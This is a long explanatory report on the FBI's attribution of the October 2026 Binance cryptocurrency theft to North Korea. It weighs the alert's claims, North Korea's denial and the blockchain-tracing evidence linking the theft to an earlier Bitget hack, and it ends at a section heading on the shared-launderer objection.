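# The FBI's attribution of the October 2026 Binance theft to North Korea

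## The theft, the accused group and the order of events

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. On 31 October, the FBI said that North Korea was responsible and tied the attack to TraderTraitor, its name for North Korean state hacking aimed at cryptocurrency firms. North Korea denied the charge on 3 November.

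An attribution is a judgment about who carried out a cyberattack, usually made with a stated or implied degree of confidence. Anyone can examine part of the evidence in this case, because public ledgers record cryptocurrency transfers. Binance holds another part. Binance (2026) said in its incident report of 3 November that it would keep some technical details confidential so that other attackers could not use them.

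### Binance, hot wallets and signing

Binance is an exchange where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. It is the largest by daily trading volume, according to AFP's *Binance resumes withdrawals after $6.34 billion crypto hack* (2026). Changpeng Zhao founded it in 2017. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to a felony for failing to stop money laundering at Binance, and he resigned as chief executive. President Trump pardoned him in 2025. He remains a shareholder, according to AsiaOne's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $8b hack on Binance* (2026).

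A customer's balance at an exchange is an entry in the company's books. The exchange holds the coins at addresses it controls on blockchains, the public ledgers that record every transfer. Exchanges commonly keep part of their coins offline, where hackers have trouble reaching them. They keep the rest in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet and pay out everyday withdrawals. All the wallets Binance lists in its account of the theft are hot wallets.

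Moving coins requires a signature made with the secret key that belongs to their address. The sender writes a transaction, which gives the amount and the destination, and combines it with the key in a calculation that produces the signature. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature fits the address and that the address holds enough unspent coins. If so, they record the transfer, and no bank can reverse it. They cannot check whether the person who ordered the transfer had any right to the money.

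A large exchange processes too many withdrawals for employees to sign each one, so an internal service signs them automatically. Binance had used multi-party computation to protect the key to at least one of the wallets involved. The key exists only as separate shares, and the machines holding them produce a signature together without ever assembling the whole key. This makes the key hard to steal, but it doesn't stop an intruder who can get the signing service to sign a transaction. Binance says the attacker gained access to the service and started transactions outside the normal withdrawal process. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October could therefore report a loss of around $6.3 billion and also state that the company had found no evidence of a leaked private key.

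On the Ethereum blockchain, a feature called EIP-7702 lets an account delegate rights to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, so a single signature can authorize more than one payment. According to Binance, the attacker used the signing service to give such a contract partial control of a hot wallet. The contract could then keep moving coins without the signing service, and suspending withdrawals did not stop it. Binance had to cancel the delegation on the blockchain itself, but no single key existed to sign the cancellation, so its staff first had to devise a procedure for signing it. Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the security company NyxLab, likened the result to "a never-expiring, full-access token to a Binance hot wallet" in a comment that AsiaOne published. Binance, however, described the contract's rights as partial.

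### TraderTraitor and the Lazarus Group

In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI used the name TraderTraitor for "this specific North Korean malicious cyber activity", but nearly everyone uses it as the name of a group, and the FBI itself refers to "TraderTraitor actors". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency describes the group as state-sponsored and associates it with cryptocurrency thefts since at least 2020, according to Euronews' *FBI blames North Korea for $6.3 billion Binance crypto hack* (2026).

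Security companies also track TraderTraitor as Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces. The names differ because each company groups intrusions using its own evidence, and the groupings may not match exactly. The Lazarus Group is an older and broader label for North Korean state hackers. Kanchwala (2026), in *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*, describes TraderTraitor as a subunit of Lazarus, which is the usual view. Attributing a theft to Lazarus is therefore normally consistent with attributing it to TraderTraitor.

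Other North Korean groups steal cryptocurrency too. In an interview for *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Michael Barnhart, who researches state hackers at the security company DTEX, mentioned two of them, AppleJuice and CryptoCore. He thinks TraderTraitor stands out for how quickly it passes stolen coins to outside money launderers.

Before the Binance theft, US authorities had blamed TraderTraitor for several others:

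- DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange: $308 million. The FBI (2024) made this attribution in December 2024 together with the US Defense Department's cybercrime centre and Japan's National Police Agency.
- Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai: about $1.5 billion, on or about 21 February 2025. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft until Binance's, which was more than four times its size.
- KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency company: nearly $300 million, in April 2026, as Greig reports from the FBI.

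The exchange Bitget also blamed North Korean hackers for a theft of more than $387 million in October 2026, but that accusation came from the company. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency for governments and businesses, puts the losses from suspected North Korean hacks between 2021 and 2026 at more than $13 billion, according to Greig. If that total includes the Binance theft, as its dates suggest, the theft accounts for nearly half of it. In that case, the total isn't evidence about who robbed Binance, because including the theft already assumes that North Korean hackers were responsible.

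Experts cited by AsiaOne say that North Korea uses such thefts to pay for its nuclear programme and to obtain foreign currency, which UN sanctions have made scarce.

### From the theft to the denial

The theft began at 20:05 UTC on Thursday 29 October (16:05 in New York). Binance says that within four minutes the attacker had moved 233.46 million XRP from five hot wallets to an address under the attacker's control. The attacker also took about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP (XRP, SOL and OP are the coins of three other blockchains). An internal alert about large transfers then prompted Binance to investigate, but the attacker still took 18,270 bitcoin and turned to the Ethereum wallet. Most of the money moved in about 20 minutes. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, went through at 23:56 UTC, and Binance cancelled the delegation at 00:10 UTC on 30 October.

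Private investigators made the first attributions, within hours of the theft. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) is dated the day of the theft. TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, named TraderTraitor "with high confidence". It said it drew on blockchain activity and other intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Jonathan Levin, the chief executive of Chainalysis, wrote that the theft was "likely" the work of TraderTraitor and cited links to an earlier hack. By 30 October, ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who publishes his traces of stolen coins online, had also pointed to North Korea.

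Press reports did not always distinguish "likely" from "high confidence". Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, wrote that both firms had a high degree of confidence. Binance named nobody at this stage, and its spokesperson said only that the company was working with law enforcement to confirm who the criminals were.

The FBI published its alert blaming North Korea on Saturday 31 October, two days after the theft, and ABC News ran the Associated Press story, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026), that evening. In the alert, the bureau also asked exchanges and other firms to block transactions linked to the thieves' addresses. The US Secret Service joined the accusation over the weekend. Much of the coverage dates from November, including Euronews' report on 1 November and Greig's on 2 November.

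Also on 1 November, Binance began to reopen withdrawals in phases. Sources disagree on whether deposits had ever stopped. In its notice of 30 October, Binance said it had suspended both deposits and withdrawals, but Malinga reported in *Binance resumes withdrawals after crypto heist* (2026) that deposits stayed open throughout. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026), withdrawals were back by 26 November except on a few networks under maintenance.

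On 3 November, North Korea denied involvement and Binance published its incident report. The press took up the report's account of fake job interviews and an internal AI tool, as in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026), published the same day. In the report, Binance named North Korea as the culprit for the first time, but it did so by citing the FBI, so this is not a separate finding.

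### Why the reported loss varies

Accounts of the theft give at least six dollar figures.

| Who gave the figure | Loss | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | more than $6 billion | a round figure |
| Binance | about $6.34 billion | assets affected, in the report of 3 November |
| TRM Labs | about $6.36 billion | each coin at its price when it moved |
| TRM Labs | about $6.23 billion | the same coins at 00:30 UTC on 30 October |
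| Chainalysis | $6.4 billion | headline figure, 30 October |
| Chainalysis | about $5.912 billion | value at the time of the theft |

The thieves took coins, so the dollar value of the theft depends on when the coins are priced. TRM Labs priced them twice, and its two estimates differ by $130 million, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). The market was falling that evening, and *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (Huamani, 2026) reported that bitcoin dropped 3.2%, to under $79,000. At about that price, the 18,270 stolen bitcoin were worth some $1.44 billion, and a 3.2% drop lowers their value by nearly $50 million.

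The other coins can account for the remainder. Part of the haul was in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers keep them worth one dollar each even when the market falls. The two main issuers, Tether and Circle, said they had together frozen more than $2.3 billion. If those tokens left Binance as stablecoins, about $4 billion of the haul was exposed to the market. A loss of $130 million on $4 billion is a little over 3%, close to bitcoin's fall.

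Differences in when the coins were priced can also explain the $20 million gap between Binance's and TRM Labs' figures, which is about 0.3% of the total. The $6.4 billion in the title of Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) matches TRM Labs' figure rounded to one decimal place. The $5.912 billion that EconoTimes attributes to Chainalysis is harder to explain. Like TRM Labs' figure, it is based on prices at the time of the theft, but it is about 7% lower. Prices moved by much less than that, so Chainalysis had probably counted fewer coins or fewer addresses for that figure.

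The "$8b" in AsiaOne's headline is in Singapore dollars. TRM Labs counted transfers on ten blockchains, totaling $6.36 billion. Martin gave the same total but wrote of 20 blockchains; TRM Labs' own count is the one to use.

None of this affected what customers were owed, because Binance replaced the missing coins in kind. Binance (2026) explained in an update of 31 October that it used its emergency reserve (the Secure Asset Fund for Users), part of its futures insurance fund and its corporate treasury. It reported covering 90% of the loss that day, 95% on 1 November and 98% in the report of 3 November. The remainder was thinly traded tokens, which take longer to buy.

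## What the FBI alleged and how North Korea answered

The FBI accused North Korea in a cyber alert, a public notice that warns companies about an attack and asks for their help. Muncaster (2026), in *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea’s TraderTraitor*, describes the alert as brief. In the passages that he and other reporters quote, the FBI also asks companies to block transactions, describes what the thieves are doing with the coins, predicts what they will do next and lists the blockchain addresses involved.

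### The alert, claim by claim

The FBI wrote in its alert that North Korea "was responsible for the theft of more than $6 billion in virtual assets", according to The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026). The bureau stated this as fact, without a qualifier such as "likely". It also blamed the country, not just hackers from it, which implies that the thieves worked for the state. Readers can't check either point from the alert.

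By using the name TraderTraitor, the FBI connects the theft to earlier ones it has given the same name, including Bybit's. The shared name isn't separate evidence, because the FBI decides which attacks the name covers. To test the connection, a reader would need something the Binance theft shares with an earlier one, such as a blockchain address. Private tracing firms say they have found such links.

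The FBI also wrote that it "has observed TraderTraitor actors converting stolen assets primarily into Ethereum", meaning ether, the coin of the Ethereum blockchain. This claim is easier to check because the conversions are on public ledgers. On 2 November, Muncaster reported that Elliptic, another tracing firm, had counted about 584,000 ether in the thieves' hands, worth $1.32 billion, some of it converted from TRX, the coin of the Tron blockchain. The thieves also held 18,327 bitcoin, slightly more than they had taken from Binance, and had not moved some $439 million in XRP, SOL and NEAR. The FBI's description therefore fits the coins converted by then, but much of the haul was still unconverted.

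The ledgers do not show who made the conversions. Michael Barnhart, the DTEX researcher, told Greig that the outside launderers who take over TraderTraitor's coins are Chinese and pay a lump sum or a percentage for them. He thinks that people who believe they are watching North Korea move the money "are actually just watching Chinese launderers at work". If he is right, North Korea could still have carried out the theft, but the FBI either misidentified the people converting the coins or counts the launderers as TraderTraitor actors.

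The FBI expected the thieves to launder the ether further through decentralised finance (DeFi) and instant swap services. DeFi services offer trading and lending through software that runs on a blockchain, often without an operator who can turn a customer away. Instant swap services let users quickly exchange one coin for another. Anyone can check the forecast against later transfers, but a correct forecast would be weak evidence of who the thief is, because almost any thief with billions in traceable coins would look for services like these.

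The list of addresses is the most useful part of the alert for outsiders, because anyone can look up an address and see whether its coins came from Binance's wallets. The lookup doesn't show who owns the address, so readers have to trust the FBI's claim that TraderTraitor uses these addresses.

The bureau and its partners asked companies to "block transactions with or derived from" the addresses. The request also covers coins that have already left a listed address, so companies have to trace their customers' coins to comply. The companies Muncaster lists include exchanges, DeFi services and blockchain analytics firms. They also include the operators of RPC nodes, the servers that pass users' transactions to a blockchain, and of THORNodes, the computers that run THORChain, a service for swapping coins between blockchains.

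A company could block the addresses without knowing who controls them, but naming North Korea adds legal pressure. US sanctions prohibit dealings with the North Korean government, so a company under US jurisdiction that handles the coins after the alert risks penalties.

The FBI wrote that it had observed the conversions together with the Secret Service, which investigates financial crime as well as protecting the president, and IRS Criminal Investigation, the law enforcement arm of the US tax agency. Both agencies joined the request to block the coins, but in the quoted passages only the FBI says that North Korea was responsible. The Secret Service made its accusation in a separate message. Greig reports that the agency also said there that within minutes of the attack it had worked with the industry and the Justice Department to freeze "a significant portion" of the coins. The agency could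 do this without knowing who the thief was, so its speed is not a sign that it already knew.

### What the alert leaves out

Greig, Muncaster and the news agency Yonhap, whose story The Korea Times ran, all quote the alert, as does Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. None of them reports that the FBI gave:

- the name of a suspect, or of the government body that the hackers work for
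- malware, login records or other evidence from Binance's computers
- an explanation of how the hackers got in
- the reasoning that led from the theft to TraderTraitor
- a level of confidence.

US intelligence agencies often grade their judgments as low, moderate or high confidence. The FBI did not state a confidence level, though its wording implies that it was very sure. TRM Labs was more explicit about its certainty, saying "high confidence", as was Chainalysis' chief executive, who said "likely".

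President Trump sounded less sure than the FBI. On Friday 30 October, the day before the alert, he told reporters in the Oval Office that the United States did not yet know who was responsible and was looking into it, according to Federalna's Bosnian report *Trump o hakerskom napadu na Binance* (2026). At a Halloween party at his Mar-a-Lago estate, apparently after the FBI had published its alert, he said, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Kim and Kim's Associated Press report *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*. He added that investigators might still conclude that it was.

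Trump may not have been briefed, or may have been speaking loosely. His remark made the US government's public statements inconsistent that weekend, but it isn't evidence that the FBI was wrong. Other departments have since treated the attribution as settled.

### The Bybit alert

The FBI had published a very similar alert about Bybit 20 months earlier. It blamed North Korea in the first sentence, named TraderTraitor in the second, and went on to the conversions, the expected laundering, the request to companies and the addresses. The two differ mainly in their details:

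| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the alert | 26 February 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
| Time since the theft | five days | two days |
| Conversions so far | some of the coins, into bitcoin and other coins | mainly into ether |
| What the FBI expected | further laundering, then conversion into ordinary currency | further laundering through DeFi and instant swap services |
| Evidence from the victim's computers | none | none reported |

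The Bybit alert lists 51 Ethereum addresses, although the FBI also wrote that the coins were spread over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. The FBI described the 51 as "operated by or closely connected to" TraderTraitor actors. This wording could also cover addresses that belong to somebody else, such as a launderer, which would fit Barnhart's account of how the group works.

SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge* reported that technical details of the Bybit attack were emerging at about the same time as the FBI's alert, which contains none. The first detailed account of the Binance break-in also came from outside the FBI, when the company gave one three days after the FBI's accusation.

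The FBI seems to routinely leave evidence of the intrusion out of this kind of notice, so its absence from the Binance alert isn't a sign that the bureau's evidence is weak. But outsiders can't judge from the alert how strong the case is.

### A fuller public case: Sony and WannaCry

US authorities have published far more evidence against North Korean hackers before. In June 2018 an FBI agent swore an affidavit of more than 170 pages before a federal magistrate judge in Los Angeles, supporting charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer (Shields, 2018, *Criminal Complaint*). The affidavit focused on three attacks. Hackers stole data from Sony Pictures and disabled thousands of its computers in November 2014, shortly before the studio's planned release of *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong Un. They stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in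 February 2016. In May 2017 they released WannaCry 2.0, a program that locked computers around the world, and demanded a ransom to unlock them.

Shields says his evidence came from investigators' analysis of the victims' computers and from about 1,000 email and social media accounts, which they examined using about 100 search warrants. Investigators also obtained dozens of other court orders and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to foreign countries. Mandiant, a cybersecurity company working for the prosecutors, contributed too.

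His argument has several steps:

1. The same people carried out the attacks. The attackers had used the same devices, email accounts, aliases and internet addresses against different victims. Their malware also had parts in common, including encryption keys and a distinctive data table.
2. These people used the alias "Kim Hyon Woo". One email account under that name shared a computer with at least three accounts used against several victims, including Sony and the Bangladeshi bank, or had served to register them.
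3. The alias led to Park. He had used a set of accounts under his real name while working in Dalian, China, and Shields found numerous connections between these and the hackers' accounts.
4. Park worked for the state. His employer, Chosun Expo, was a front company for the North Korean government and had ties to one of its hacking organisations, known as Lab 110.

Readers can't repeat the searches, but they can look for weak points in this chain. Shields himself acknowledges one, which is that Park was not necessarily the only person who used the accounts in his name. Security companies can also compare the malware samples without relying on the FBI. IELR Blog, which covers international law enforcement, argued that this amount of detail makes charges against state hackers more credible.

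The complaint is an accusation, and Shields had to show only probable cause, which is enough for an arrest warrant but far less than a conviction requires. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* ends with the usual reminder that the defendant is presumed innocent. No trial followed, since Park was probably in North Korea, as PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reported. A later indictment added two defendants, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, and in it the US Department of Justice alleged that all three belonged to units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency.

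The 2018 case supports the general claim that the Lazarus Group works for the North Korean state, but it does not show who robbed Binance eight years later. Nothing comparable to steps 1 to 3 is public for the Binance theft, except the links tracing firms have drawn between blockchain addresses.

### Why an alert takes days and a prosecution takes years

In December 2014, within a month of the Sony attack, the FBI blamed North Korea for it. Prosecutors filed the complaint three and a half years later, after what the US Department of Justice called "a complex, multi-year investigation".

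An alert is useful only if it comes quickly. Greig reports that Elliptic calculated the Binance thieves were moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, so a list of addresses goes out of date within hours. The FBI can publish one without a judge's approval or the name of a suspect. The list is useful even if the FBI has the wrong culprit, because the coins are stolen either way.

Much of the information was also available immediately. The transfers were public, TRM Labs had attributed the theft the day it happened, and the FBI had years of files on TraderTraitor for comparison. Even so, two days was fast compared with the DMM Bitcoin theft of May 2024, which the FBI did not publicly blame on TraderTraitor until that December.

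A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed a particular crime, using evidence that a court will accept. Blockchain records are rarely enough on their own. Investigators need to connect an address to a device or an account and then to a person, usually with records that email providers and other companies hold. They need court orders to get these records, and requests to foreign governments can take months. Investigators of the Binance theft face a further obstacle because the attackers used a self-destruct mechanism that erased their tools and traces as they went, according to the company's chief executive, Richard Teng.

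Prosecutors often have little reason to rush to file charges, either. North Korea will not extradite its hackers, and suspects who learn they have been charged can avoid countries that might. Prosecutors can keep charges secret for a time, though, as they did for three months with Park's.

### Kim Yo Jong's denial

North Korea answered through Kim Yo Jong, the sister of leader Kim Jong Un and a department director in the ruling party's Central Committee. Her statement was dated 2 November, and the state news agency KCNA carried it the next day, according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026). She called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation" and accused the United States of "blindly linking" her country to cybercrimes whenever they occur. She also said the announcement violated North Korea's sovereignty by damaging the country's image.

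The fullest English account is The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026), another Yonhap story. In it, Kim Yo Jong said the FBI claimed to have information that a hacking organisation "supported" by North Korea was involved. The FBI had made a stronger charge, that North Korea itself was responsible.

She also hinted that the United States might have been behind the theft. She said the Trump administration had announced soon after taking office that it would confiscate stolen cryptocurrency and use it as a strategic reserve, and that anyone who looks at who gets the recovered coins "may get a clue about who is behind the hacking incident".

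The premise is partly true. In March 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, which holds bitcoin forfeited to the government. But the order exempts assets that should be returned to crime victims, and US officials say they are helping Binance recover its coins. Even if the government kept some of them, benefiting from the theft would not show that it had carried it out, and Kim Yo Jong did not say how it could have.

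In the passages that the Associated Press, Yonhap and Xinhua quote, she offered no evidence, named no other suspect and did not dispute any address or transfer. The agencies describe her statement as a denial or a dismissal, but she attacks the accusation there without saying outright that North Korea did not take the coins. A denial is little evidence either way, because North Korea has mostly denied involvement in the major attacks that others have linked to it, as Kim and Kim note, and it would have reason to deny this one whether or not it was guilty.

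A senior official at South Korea's unification ministry, which handles relations with the North, told reporters that Kim Yo Jong, who made the statement, had never before commented on hacking accusations, and that North Korea's foreign ministry usually issued such replies. The official took her involvement as a sign that Pyongyang was treating the matter seriously and cared about its image.

On 4 November KCNA published a second statement, in which she called the accusation a sign of "US hostile policy" and said she saw "no need" for talks with Washington. According to AsiaOne's *North Korea denies Binance accusation, refuses dialogue with Washington* (2026), she also complained about US military drills with South Korea, the demand that the North give up its nuclear weapons and a State Department report on human trafficking. Trump had said in August that he wanted to meet Kim Jong Un later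 in the year, and there was speculation about a summit in November.

### Why a government may withhold its evidence

The FBI has published more than North Korea, including addresses that outsiders can check, but it has not published the evidence linking those addresses to the North Korean state. There are ordinary reasons to withhold it. If it comes from intercepted messages or access to the hackers' computers, publishing it would show them what access to cut off. Naming the accounts that investigators are watching would also alert them. Some of the material may belong to Binance, which is also withholding technical details, or to foreign agencies that shared it in confidence. Even in the 2018 affidavit, Shields wrote that he was including only what he needed to show probable cause.

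But a government could also give these reasons, such as the need to protect its sources, if its evidence were thin and it had relied too heavily on a familiar suspect. Outsiders can consider the FBI's record, including the evidence it eventually produced for its early accusation over Sony. They can also ask whether people with access to different evidence agree. Other governments would be best placed to answer, especially South Korea's, which watches the North more closely than most.

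### How governments have responded

According to Kim and Kim, South Korea's foreign ministry said on 2 November that North Korean cyber activities were a growing threat and that Seoul was working closely with the United States. But on 5 November a unification ministry official said that Seoul had not begun to discuss sanctions, because the circumstances of the theft had not been fully established. The foreign ministry said separately that it was reviewing possible measures, including cyber sanctions of its own, but had not decided. The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026) reports both ministries' positions on sanctions.

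This neither endorses the FBI's conclusion nor casts doubt on it. The unification ministry's job includes keeping dialogue with the North possible, so it has a diplomatic reason to go slowly. Seoul may also not have seen the American evidence. When Yonhap asked the US State Department about coordinating sanctions, a spokesperson replied on 7 November that governments should work together against the North Korean threat and called coordinated sanctions "a strong tool". The spokesperson did not say whether Washington had shared its findings.

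The main legal step so far is a civil forfeiture suit, in which a government asks a court for ownership of property connected to a crime. On 23 November the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a suit for over $1.1 billion in coins from the theft. The Korea Daily's *Binance Hack* (2026) puts the amount at $1.15 billion, all in USDC, Circle's stablecoin. The coins were already frozen when the department sued, so they do not add to the sums in earlier announcements.

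The government does not hold the coins directly. The small news blog Bureaucracy Times, describing the court filings in *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026), reports that the stablecoin issuer Circle has agreed to create replacement tokens if prosecutors win.

Officials state as fact in the announcement that North Koreans stole the coins, but they may never have to prove it in the suit. The suit is against property, so the government generally has to show that the property came from a crime, not who committed it. If nobody claims the coins, the court can award them to the government by default. To contest the suit, North Korea would have to appear in an American court and claim the coins as its own, which is hard to imagine.

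No criminal charges or new sanctions over the theft appear to have followed by early December 2026. The US Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organisation over North Korean schemes on 28 October, the day before the theft. Those sanctions concerned North Koreans who take remote IT jobs at American companies under false pretences, and the people who launder their pay (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

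## How blockchain tracing links the theft to earlier ones

The FBI did not explain in its alert how it linked the stolen coins to TraderTraitor. Private tracers have explained a little more, and much of their explanation depends on an earlier theft. In September 2026 hackers robbed Bitget, a Singaporean exchange, and the company blamed North Korea. Five weeks later, according to the tracers, coins from Binance reached an address that also received coins from Bitget.

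Blockchain tracing means following funds from address to address through the public transaction record. When funds from two thefts arrive at one address, tracers call it commingling and take it as a sign of common control. The argument against North Korea runs like this:

1. Coins left Binance's hot wallets for addresses that the thieves controlled.
2. The thieves moved some of the coins on, partly through cross-chain swaps, which exchange a coin on one blockchain for a coin on another.
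3. Some of the proceeds reached an address that also received coins stolen from Bitget.
4. The same people therefore controlled both sets of coins.
5. The same people therefore carried out both thefts.
6. North Korean hackers robbed Bitget, so they also robbed Binance.

Anyone with enough patience can check where the coins went. The claims about people are inferences.

### What each tracer claimed

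TRM Labs made the firmest claim. Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) quotes it as relying on "robust on and off-chain intelligence". On-chain intelligence comes from the public ledgers, while off-chain intelligence is everything else, which could include customer records from exchanges, intercepted messages or tips from investigators. TRM Labs did not say in that statement which of these it had.

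Chainalysis relied on less evidence, basing its assessment on what it saw on the ledgers in the hours after the theft. Its chief executive used the word "likely", but in the company's report its investigators "assess" the theft to be TraderTraitor's work, without that qualifier. The two statements are compatible, because analysts use "assess" for a judgment.

A third tracing firm, Elliptic, also used the word "likely". It linked one of the wallets that received Binance's coins to the Bitget theft, according to *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026).

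| Tracer | Culprit named | Confidence | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | TraderTraitor | "high confidence" | on-chain and off-chain intelligence |
| Chainalysis | TraderTraitor | "likely" (chief executive) | on-chain activity, links to an earlier hack |
| Elliptic | North Korea | "likely" | a receiving wallet linked to the Bitget theft |
| ZachXBT | North Korea | none reported | commingling with Bitget's coins through THORChain |

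The agreement among the four tracers is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because they all read the same ledgers. If commingling is misleading in this case, it could mislead all of them. Only TRM Labs says it had other evidence.

### Following the coins out of Binance

The first step is easy to verify because Binance has confirmed the theft and websites such as Etherscan display every Ethereum transaction. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that the main Ethereum wallet involved, which Etherscan labels Binance 14, has made 18.9 million outgoing transactions. An outsider can still find the thieves' withdrawals among them by looking for very large transfers on the evening of 29 October, or by starting from the addresses that the FBI published.

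Swaps on a single blockchain barely hinder tracing. Chainalysis watched one of the thieves' wallets exchange $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether over nearly 20 minutes. The ledger records both sides of each exchange, so a tracer can switch to following the ether.

A cross-chain swap is harder to trace because each blockchain records only its own half. With THORChain, a user who wants bitcoin sends ether to an address that the network controls and attaches a note with the bitcoin address to pay. THORChain's computers read the note and pay out from a pool of bitcoin. Around the time of the theft, 100 ether would have bought roughly 2.9 bitcoin, before fees. A tracer can read the note, or look for a bitcoin payment of about the right size a few minutes later. THORChain also keeps a public record of its swaps, so using it slows tracers down but doesn't hide the destination.

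Funds are much harder to trace through a mixer, which pools deposits from many users and lets them withdraw to new addresses without publishing which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Chainalysis found that the wallet used to run the Binance attack on Ethereum had received its starting funds through the mixer Tornado Cash. This makes it hard to trace the attacker back from the theft to an earlier wallet, and is probably one reason the tracers looked at where the coins went afterwards.

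The amount of work is another obstacle for outsiders. By late November the launderers had made tens of thousands of transactions, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). Tracers also have to decide which coins to count as stolen. If an address holds 100 legitimate ether, receives 50 stolen ether and then sends 50 on, the ledger doesn't record which 50 moved. Tracers apply a rule, such as treating the first coins in as the first out, and different rules give different answers. The choice of rule matters little when nearly everything at an address is stolen, but more after many transfers.

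To check whether coins from the Binance and Bitget thefts went to the same addresses, an outsider also needs to know which addresses the Bitget thieves used. Bitget published a tracking dashboard to help researchers identify them, according to *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million* (Grigera Naón, 2026). With the dashboard and the FBI's list, a researcher can do this check without having to trust any of the tracing firms.

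### What a shared address shows

Whoever holds the key to an address can spend everything in it. If coins from Binance and Bitget were at the same address, that is good evidence that one person or group controlled both, though there are exceptions.

An address used in two thefts may belong to a service. Exchanges, THORChain and many DeFi programs hold coins from thousands of strangers at the same addresses, so two thieves can use the same address without knowing each other. Tracing firms keep lists of such addresses to exclude them. Outsiders have less complete lists, so they are more likely to mistake a service's address for a link between thieves.

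The thief could also have planted the link to frame North Korea. Anyone can send coins to any address, and Bitget's dashboard helped people find the addresses its thieves were using, so the thief could have sent some of Binance's coins to one of them. But the thief would lose those coins to whoever held the key, so a $10 million transfer would be much better evidence than a $10 one. White gives no amount for the link that Elliptic found.

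Tracers can also use the way coins are spent to infer that addresses share an owner. A bitcoin transaction can combine coins from several addresses, and each address needs its own signature, so tracers usually assume that one owner controls them all. This assumption fails for coinjoins, in which several owners combine their coins in one transaction to hide where each came from. AsiaOne reported in late November that the launderers were using a coinjoin service more heavily. New links found after that point deserve more suspicion, but the tracers had made their attributions by 30 October.

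### Who robbed Bitget?

The link is evidence against North Korea only if North Korea robbed Bitget. The theft took place on Thursday 24 September 2026, not in October, since the press was covering it by 25 September. The thieves took about $387.5 million.

Bitget's chief executive, Gracy Chen, accused North Korea almost immediately, citing IP addresses, behavioural patterns and "on-chain signatures" (Greig, 2026, *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform*).

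An IP address identifies a connection to the internet. Bitget's systems could have recorded the addresses the intruders connected from, and investigators could have matched them to earlier North Korean attacks. The FBI used such matches in its 2018 complaint over Sony and WannaCry. But hackers often connect through rented servers or other people's computers, so a match is much stronger evidence if no other group used the same machine. Chen did not list the addresses in the remarks that Greig reports, so outsiders can't judge how good the match was. A good match would be the most valuable of her clues, because it concerns the people who broke in rather than those who moved the money.

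Her other clues are vaguer. "Behavioural patterns" could refer to what the intruders did inside Bitget's network or to how they handled the coins. "On-chain signatures" presumably means habits visible on the ledgers. Greig adds that other researchers found links between Bitget's coins and earlier thefts that investigators had blamed on the Lazarus Group. If those links are also cases of commingling, the argument uses the same inference twice, first to tie Bitget to North Korea and then to tie Binance to Bitget.

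Chen's accusation warrants caution because she made it within about a day, when the security firms Mandiant and SlowMist had only begun to help. An exchange that has lost its customers' coins also looks less careless if a government stole them. Grigera Naón reports the accusation as a suspicion. Chen spoke of groups linked to North Korea and, in these reports, did not name TraderTraitor. Other North Korean groups also steal cryptocurrency, so the Bitget link is stronger evidence against the country than against TraderTraitor in particular.

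The two break-ins were also similar. Chen said the intruders had tricked Bitget's internal approval system into authorising the transfers, rather than stealing its private keys. At Binance, too, the attacker got the company's systems to sign the transfers. Donnelly considers the method the same. The similarity is helpful evidence because it doesn't depend on who laundered the coins. But Chen described the Bitget method publicly, so another group could have copied it, although five weeks is not long to prepare an attack on the world's largest exchange.

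A link between the two thefts can't, on its own, make North Korea's guilt in the Binance theft more certain than its guilt in the Bitget theft. If the same people certainly committed both, and the attribution of the Bitget theft is 80% likely to be right, then the attribution of the Binance theft is also 80% likely to be right, unless there is other evidence.

### The shared-launderer objection

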